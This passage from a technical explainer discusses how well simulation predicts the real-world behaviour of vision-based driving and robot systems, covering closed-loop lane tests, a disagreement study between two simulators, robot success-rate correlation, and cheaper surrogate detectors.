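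The laps with unaltered images show most directly why closed-loop testing matters. For all three networks, the distributions of steering angles on the real track and in the simulator were statistically indistinguishable. But the cars' positions in the lane differed, and the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have made the simulator look more faithful than it was. Some of the difference in position may be measurement error, because the real car couldn't record its own position. Another network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a road 52 centimetres wide.

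### Do two simulators agree on the same test?

A tester without a real car can at least run the same test in a second simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians, in a deliberately simple scene with one car on a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings.

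A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising tests, varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them. They then ran each set in the other simulator:

| Simulator that produced the scenarios | Unsafe there | Also unsafe in the other | Safe there | Also safe in the other | Same result in both |
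|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) | 53% |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) | 94% |

For the scenarios from PreScan, the simulators gave the same result only 53% of the time, compared with the 47% expected from unrelated results with the same totals. Comparing only the totals, 229 and 236, would hide this disagreement.

Of the 400 PreScan scenarios, 189 gave different results in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of these, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close in Pro-SiVIC. PeVi only warns and never brakes, so its detections can't have changed the car's path, and these differences must come from how the simulators move the car and the pedestrian. In the other 83, PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not the other. Rendering could explain at most these 83 differences, or 21% of the 400 scenarios. Some of them may have other causes,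 because PeVi first locates objects with a separate sensor and uses the camera only to classify them.

The failures also depended mostly on the car's speed in PreScan, but mostly on the pedestrian's direction in Pro-SiVIC. In both sets of scenarios, however, PeVi failed every time the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

Researchers have since turned this kind of comparison into a filter that keeps only failures that occur in several simulators. According to Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), this makes the detected failures more valid. The filter should remove faults specific to one simulator, but it can't remove faults they share. If none of the simulators renders glare on a wet road, a detector may wrongly pass in all of them.

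### Can simulation predict how often a robot succeeds?

Robot arms are cheaper to test than cars, so researchers can compare success rates over hundreds of real attempts. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes from single photographs of real workspaces. They turned the objects the robot touches into meshes and used Gaussian splatting for the background. They tested versions of π0.5, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements.

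They compared success rates in simulation and reality on ten tasks, with 30 real attempts at each. The correlation was 0.887, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line. With only ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.97.

The simulation also put the tasks in almost the right order. For each task, Zhang and colleagues found the largest difference in real success rate between it and any task that the simulation ranked on the wrong side of it. These differences averaged 0.66 percentage points. One attempt out of 30 is 3.3 points, so any tasks in the wrong order must have been nearly tied.

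Real and simulated success rates can differ even when their correlation is high. On one task, the robot succeeded in 50.0% of real attempts and 73.3% of simulated ones. The correlation also compares easy tasks with hard ones, so it can be high even if the camera positions or lighting that make the robot fail at a task in simulation are not the ones that make it fail in reality.

The correlation also doesn't separate the effects of vision from those of physical contact. The program that builds the scenes uses a vision-language model's general knowledge to guess each object's weight and friction. If a simulated cup slips out of the gripper, the cause may be a wrong guess about the cup's weight or friction, even if the robot saw the cup correctly.

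Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating vision. They tested the same policies in the real workspaces before and after changing what the camera saw. Average success fell from 32.7% to 13.3% when they moved the camera, 25.7% with a different table texture, 26.3% with different lighting and 29.0% with different objects in the background. None of these changes should affect the physics much, so most of the drop probably comes from vision. Making the same changes in simulation and comparing the drops would test the simulator better than comparing ten tasks of different difficulty.

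### Replacing the detector with something cheaper

Each step of a closed-loop test requires generating a new image and running the vision model on it. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, reduced this computation with a surrogate, a small network that imitates the detector's errors without using images. For each car or pedestrian, the surrogate takes information the simulator already has or can quickly compute, such as position, speed, size and how much of the object is hidden. It returns the probability that the detector would find the object and a range of positions the detector might report. The planner, the part of the software that decides where to drive and when to brake, then uses these as if they came from the real detector.

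To train the surrogate, the researchers ran the full detector on simulated scenes and recorded which objects it found and where it placed them. They then adjusted the surrogate to maximise

Σ [log P(d_i | s_i) + d_i log P(y_i | s_i)],

where s_i holds the facts about object i, d_i is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it didn't, and y_i is the position it reported. The first term teaches the surrogate when the detector misses things, and the second teaches it how far off the reported positions are.

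Sadeghi and colleagues made surrogates for two lidar detectors and tested them in CARLA. In one scenario, the car ahead swerves into the next lane and reveals a parked car, so the software has to brake. The surrogates cut the computing time by a factor of 20. The same approach could work for cameras, perhaps with lighting as another input.

However, these surrogates can't produce false detections, so testing with them would never reveal a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there. They also treat each object separately, except that they account for how much of it is hidden. A surrogate's output depends only on its inputs, so if those don't include glare, it will give a pedestrian in low sun the same chance of detection as one in the shade. Surrogates also couldn't be used to find the misleading surface patterns that UNDREAM searches for, because they don't take pixels as input.

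A surrogate can also get the timing of errors wrong. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. A surrogate that decides each image independently will miss all five images in only one of every 100,000 five-image stretches. Real misses tend to cluster, because glare or a passing shadow may last half a second. Five misses in a row were enough to cause the collision in the braking example. Some researchers have built surrogates that also model how errors depend on time.

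For comparison, Sadeghi and colleagues also gave the driving software the true positions of all objects. Testers can do the same to find out whether vision caused a crash. If the car still crashes with the true positions, a vision error wasn't necessary for the crash. If it no longer crashes, the detector's errors contributed, although a better planner might have coped with them.

For tests that need real images, a tester can use the surrogate to search many scenarios and then run the most dangerous ones with the full renderer and detector. This catches the surrogate's false alarms but not the failures it missed. Stocco's slides describe a similar compromise between fast and slow simulators. A program is trained on scenarios that have run in both, predicts whether their results would agree on a new scenario, and uses the fast simulator alone only when it is sufficiently certain that they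 would.
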